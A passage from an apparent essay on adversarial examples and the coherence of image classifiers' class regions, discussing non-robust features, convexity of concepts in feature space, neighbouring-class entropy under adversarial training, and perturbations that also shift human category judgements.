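$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x + \delta)\big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the class, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. For example, a coordinate that is 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other predicts the class perfectly, but changing it by 0.02 can reverse the prediction.

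To find out whether adversarial perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on deliberately mislabelled images:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "frog".
2. Use an ordinarily trained network to compute a small perturbation that makes it classify the dog as a frog.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label "frog", although people still see a dog.
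4. Repeat this for the whole training set, train a new network on the results, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version they drew the new class at random for each image. In the other they used the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". The table gives the new network's test accuracy. Restricted ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes.

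| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class next in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10 per cent. The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned from the visible shapes would classify every dog in the test set as a frog and get almost every image wrong. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of frogs.

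Several researchers replied in the journal *Distill* the same year. Gabriel Goh examined whether the perturbations also contained traces of the visible, robust features. He found some when the new class was random, but not when it was the next one in the list, so this leakage does not explain the result in the last row. Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn from another network's mistakes even without adversarial perturbations. He interpreted the original result as distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from the labels the other assigns. Copying alone does not explain why the copied behaviour helps on real photographs, so his explanation is compatible with the original one.

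In his reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled the network used to make them but not other networks. Networks trained on relabelled versions of these examples did not generalise to ordinary images. Some adversarial examples therefore appear to be plain errors, and Ilyas and colleagues accepted this. Their experiment shows that predictive, non-robust features exist, but not what proportion of adversarial examples these features explain.

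Nakkiran's result suggests a way to measure that proportion. We could sort the close directions around an image by whether training on images perturbed along them and relabelled improves accuracy on ordinary photographs. Directions that improve it would count as features, and the rest as errors. Testing the same networks on photographs from a different source would also show whether the features are characteristic of frogs or only of how one dataset was collected.

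Even if every direction passed, the class region would be coherent only in a statistical sense. A picture of a dog with an invisible frog pattern shares a statistical property with pictures of frogs, and the theory can explain why a network labels it "frog". The label is still wrong, so the region fails the purity check.

### Convex concepts in feature space

A region that looks incoherent in pixels may be easier to understand in the network's own features. This idea comes from cognitive science. In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, Gärdenfors describes human concepts through domains such as colour, force and shape, each with its own geometric or topological structure. He calls the result a conceptual space and hypothesises that natural concepts form convex regions in it. If two shades count as red, for example, so does every shade between them. Natural concepts are roughly those that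 many languages have words for and that people learn with little instruction.

In *Spaces in the Brain*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) give colours, tastes and vowels as examples of categories with regular, convex regions. They argue that convex categories are easier to learn and help people to communicate. Prototype theory holds that some members of a category are more typical than others. Convexity fits this theory because some points in a convex region are more central than others.

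The connection with prototypes also works in the other direction. Suppose each concept $k$ has a prototype $p_k$, and an item $z$ belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype. Then $z$ is closer to $p_j$ than to $p_k$ exactly when

$$(p_j - p_k) \cdot z > \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|p_j\|^2 - \|p_k\|^2\big).$$

This inequality describes a half-space, so the concepts are convex for the same reason that class regions are convex in the last feature space. The final linear layer of a network computes the same rule if its weights are $w_k = p_k$ and its offsets are $b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|p_k\|^2$.

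Tětková and colleagues set out to measure how far networks follow this pattern. Besides straight segments, they tested convexity along paths through the data:

1. Join each data point to its ten nearest neighbours in a layer's feature space.
2. Draw pairs of points with the same predicted label, and find the shortest path between them through these links.
3. Record what fraction of the points along the way have that label. Direct neighbours score 1, and pairs with no path between them score 0.

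Randomly assigned labels would score about $1/C$ for $C$ classes, which is 0.1 per cent for ImageNet and 25 per cent for a dataset with four types of human activity. All the networks scored well above this level, but this is a weak test because a layer can exceed it whenever neighbouring points tend to share a label.

Fine-tuning a pretrained network on labelled data generally made the regions more convex. Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning also tended to have higher recall afterwards, meaning the network found a larger share of their true members. This links convexity to the coverage check only weakly, since the correlation was 0.22 for paths through the data and 0.24 for straight segments, and convexity therefore accounted for about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in recall. Jensen describes the relationship more strongly in the university's announcement, as if more convex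 regions meant better learning in general.

Convexity may also be related to human judgement. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that the convexity of vision transformers correlated with how closely the networks matched data on people's behaviour, both before and after fine-tuning. This correlation does not show that any particular region matches a human concept.

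In the last layer, convexity is not evidence of coherence, since every class region there is convex whatever the network has learned. Animals and clubs labelled "bat" could form two distant clusters in one convex region, with no data between them. The shortest path through the data between the clusters might then run through pictures of other classes, which would lower the path-based score. Tětková and colleagues found that this score stayed below 100 per cent in the last layer for their human-activity data, and they suggest that the class regions may contain several disconnected groups of data.

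Metamers are a more serious problem for this view. A metamer and its photograph lie at almost the same point in feature space, even if the metamer looks like noise. A region can therefore seem coherent in a late layer because the network has already discarded the difference between a photograph and noise, but in pixel space the region still contains both.

It is unclear whether a network layer is a conceptual space in Gärdenfors's sense. Researchers can build a conceptual space from people's judgements of similarity, whereas a network learns its features from labels or other data. Whether a region is convex also depends on the coordinates, because stretching, rotating or shifting a space keeps convex regions convex, but bending it may not.

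We could settle this by taking points between two photographs of the same class in feature space and using a fixed image prior to search for images that produce those activations. People would then name the images. If they usually named the shared class, and named other classes for points outside the region, the convex region would correspond to a human concept. If no image produced the intermediate activations, or people could not recognise the images that did, convexity would describe only the network's internal computations.

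### The classes next to an image

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from images, and it can also change which classes lie on the other side. Paiton and colleagues recorded the new label in each of the 50 close directions around their test images. With ten images per class, this gave 500 labels for each original class. They summarised the variety of these labels by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

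where $p_k$ is the share of label $k$. The entropy is zero if all 500 labels are the same. With natural logarithms, as written here, it reaches $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ if the nine other classes are equally common.

| Original class | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | WideResNet-70-16, ordinary | WideResNet-70-16, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
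| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

On the ResNet-50, the entropy rose for eight of the ten classes. If the logarithms are natural, the change for deer is equivalent to a rise from about four equally common neighbours to about seven, and the change for ship to a fall from nearly six to four. On the larger network, the entropy rose for only six classes, and by just 0.01 for airplane. If each class were independently as likely to rise as to fall, at least six of the ten would rise about 38 per cent of the time. The entropy for cat rose sharply on one network and fell on the other, so the effect is not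 consistent even for the same class.

Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the classes near an image less related to it in meaning. Entropy alone cannot show this, because it measures only how varied the labels are. If all 500 neighbours of the cat images were ships, the entropy would be zero. It would be 0.69 if half were dogs and half were deer, even though dogs and deer are more like cats than ships are.

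The perturbed pictures suggest the opposite. Paiton and colleagues observe that it seemed to take more meaningful changes to alter the adversarially trained network's classification. Some ships that it classified as cars had gained parts that looked like wheels, and one of them could pass for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12. A horse altered by a slightly longer perturbation was still clearly a horse, so length alone does not determine whether the meaning changes.

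Distance may also explain some of the extra variety. An adversarially trained network's boundary is farther from the original image, so each search goes farther and may reach classes beyond the nearest ones. A fair comparison would match the two networks for distance, then weight each neighbouring class by how similar people judge it to the original class. Lower similarity after adversarial training would support the conclusion of Paiton and colleagues. People should also name the perturbed pictures, because if a ship now looks like a car to them, the network's classifying it as a car is not evidence of an incoherent boundary.

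### Small changes that also change people's answers

The stability check assumes that people keep seeing the same thing after a small change. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this assumption by showing people photographs altered using ResNet-50 networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The photographs came from nine animal categories, including dogs, birds and crabs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of the nine categories.

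Most of the comparisons used perturbations of length up to 30, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of length 30 has little effect on what people report, and perturbations generated with the ordinary network hardly changed their answers either. But when Gaziv and colleagues generated perturbations with a network trained on adversarial examples of length 3, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

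That figure does not show that people saw another animal, because about 89 per cent of answers would also be wrong if the perturbations made the pictures unrecognisable and people guessed among nine categories. A second experiment is more informative because it used the network to push each picture towards a particular category. People chose that category in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent expected from guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target category, within the same limit, had no such effect.

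The result also held for other starting pictures. People chose the target category for 51 per cent of altered pictures when the starting pictures were photographs of the same animals from another source, and for 55 per cent when they were arbitrary images from the internet. Starting from random noise raised this to 70 per cent, although the resulting pictures were often unconvincing for some categories. People who have to choose an animal can therefore also assign noise-like pictures to a category, so a test of purity should give people and networks the same options.

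These perturbations are small compared with the distance between photographs, but large for adversarial examples. A perturbation of length 30 produces a root-mean-square change of about 20 grey levels per coordinate, which is easily visible. The altered pictures may show parts of another animal. If so, a classifier that changes its label is responding to what the picture shows, and the change should not be counted as a failure of stability.

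People still typically needed a perturbation about twice as strong as one that affected a second network with the same kind of training. Between these strengths, the network has changed its label but most people have not changed their answer, so even an adversarially trained network is not stable in this range.

Gaziv and colleagues describe the altered pictures as "wormholes" between human categories, which suggests that people's category boundaries pass close to ordinary images. They say they do not know whether every picture has such a neighbour, or whether one exists for every category. Most of their evidence comes from a single architecture.

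Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, but all of these times are short. In a stricter test, people would study each altered picture for as long as they liked and describe it in their own words. If they still named the target animal, the network's boundary would be close to a human one at that point. If they described the original animal with odd markings, the network's new label would be wrong, and the quick forced choice would have exaggerated how much people agreed with the network.
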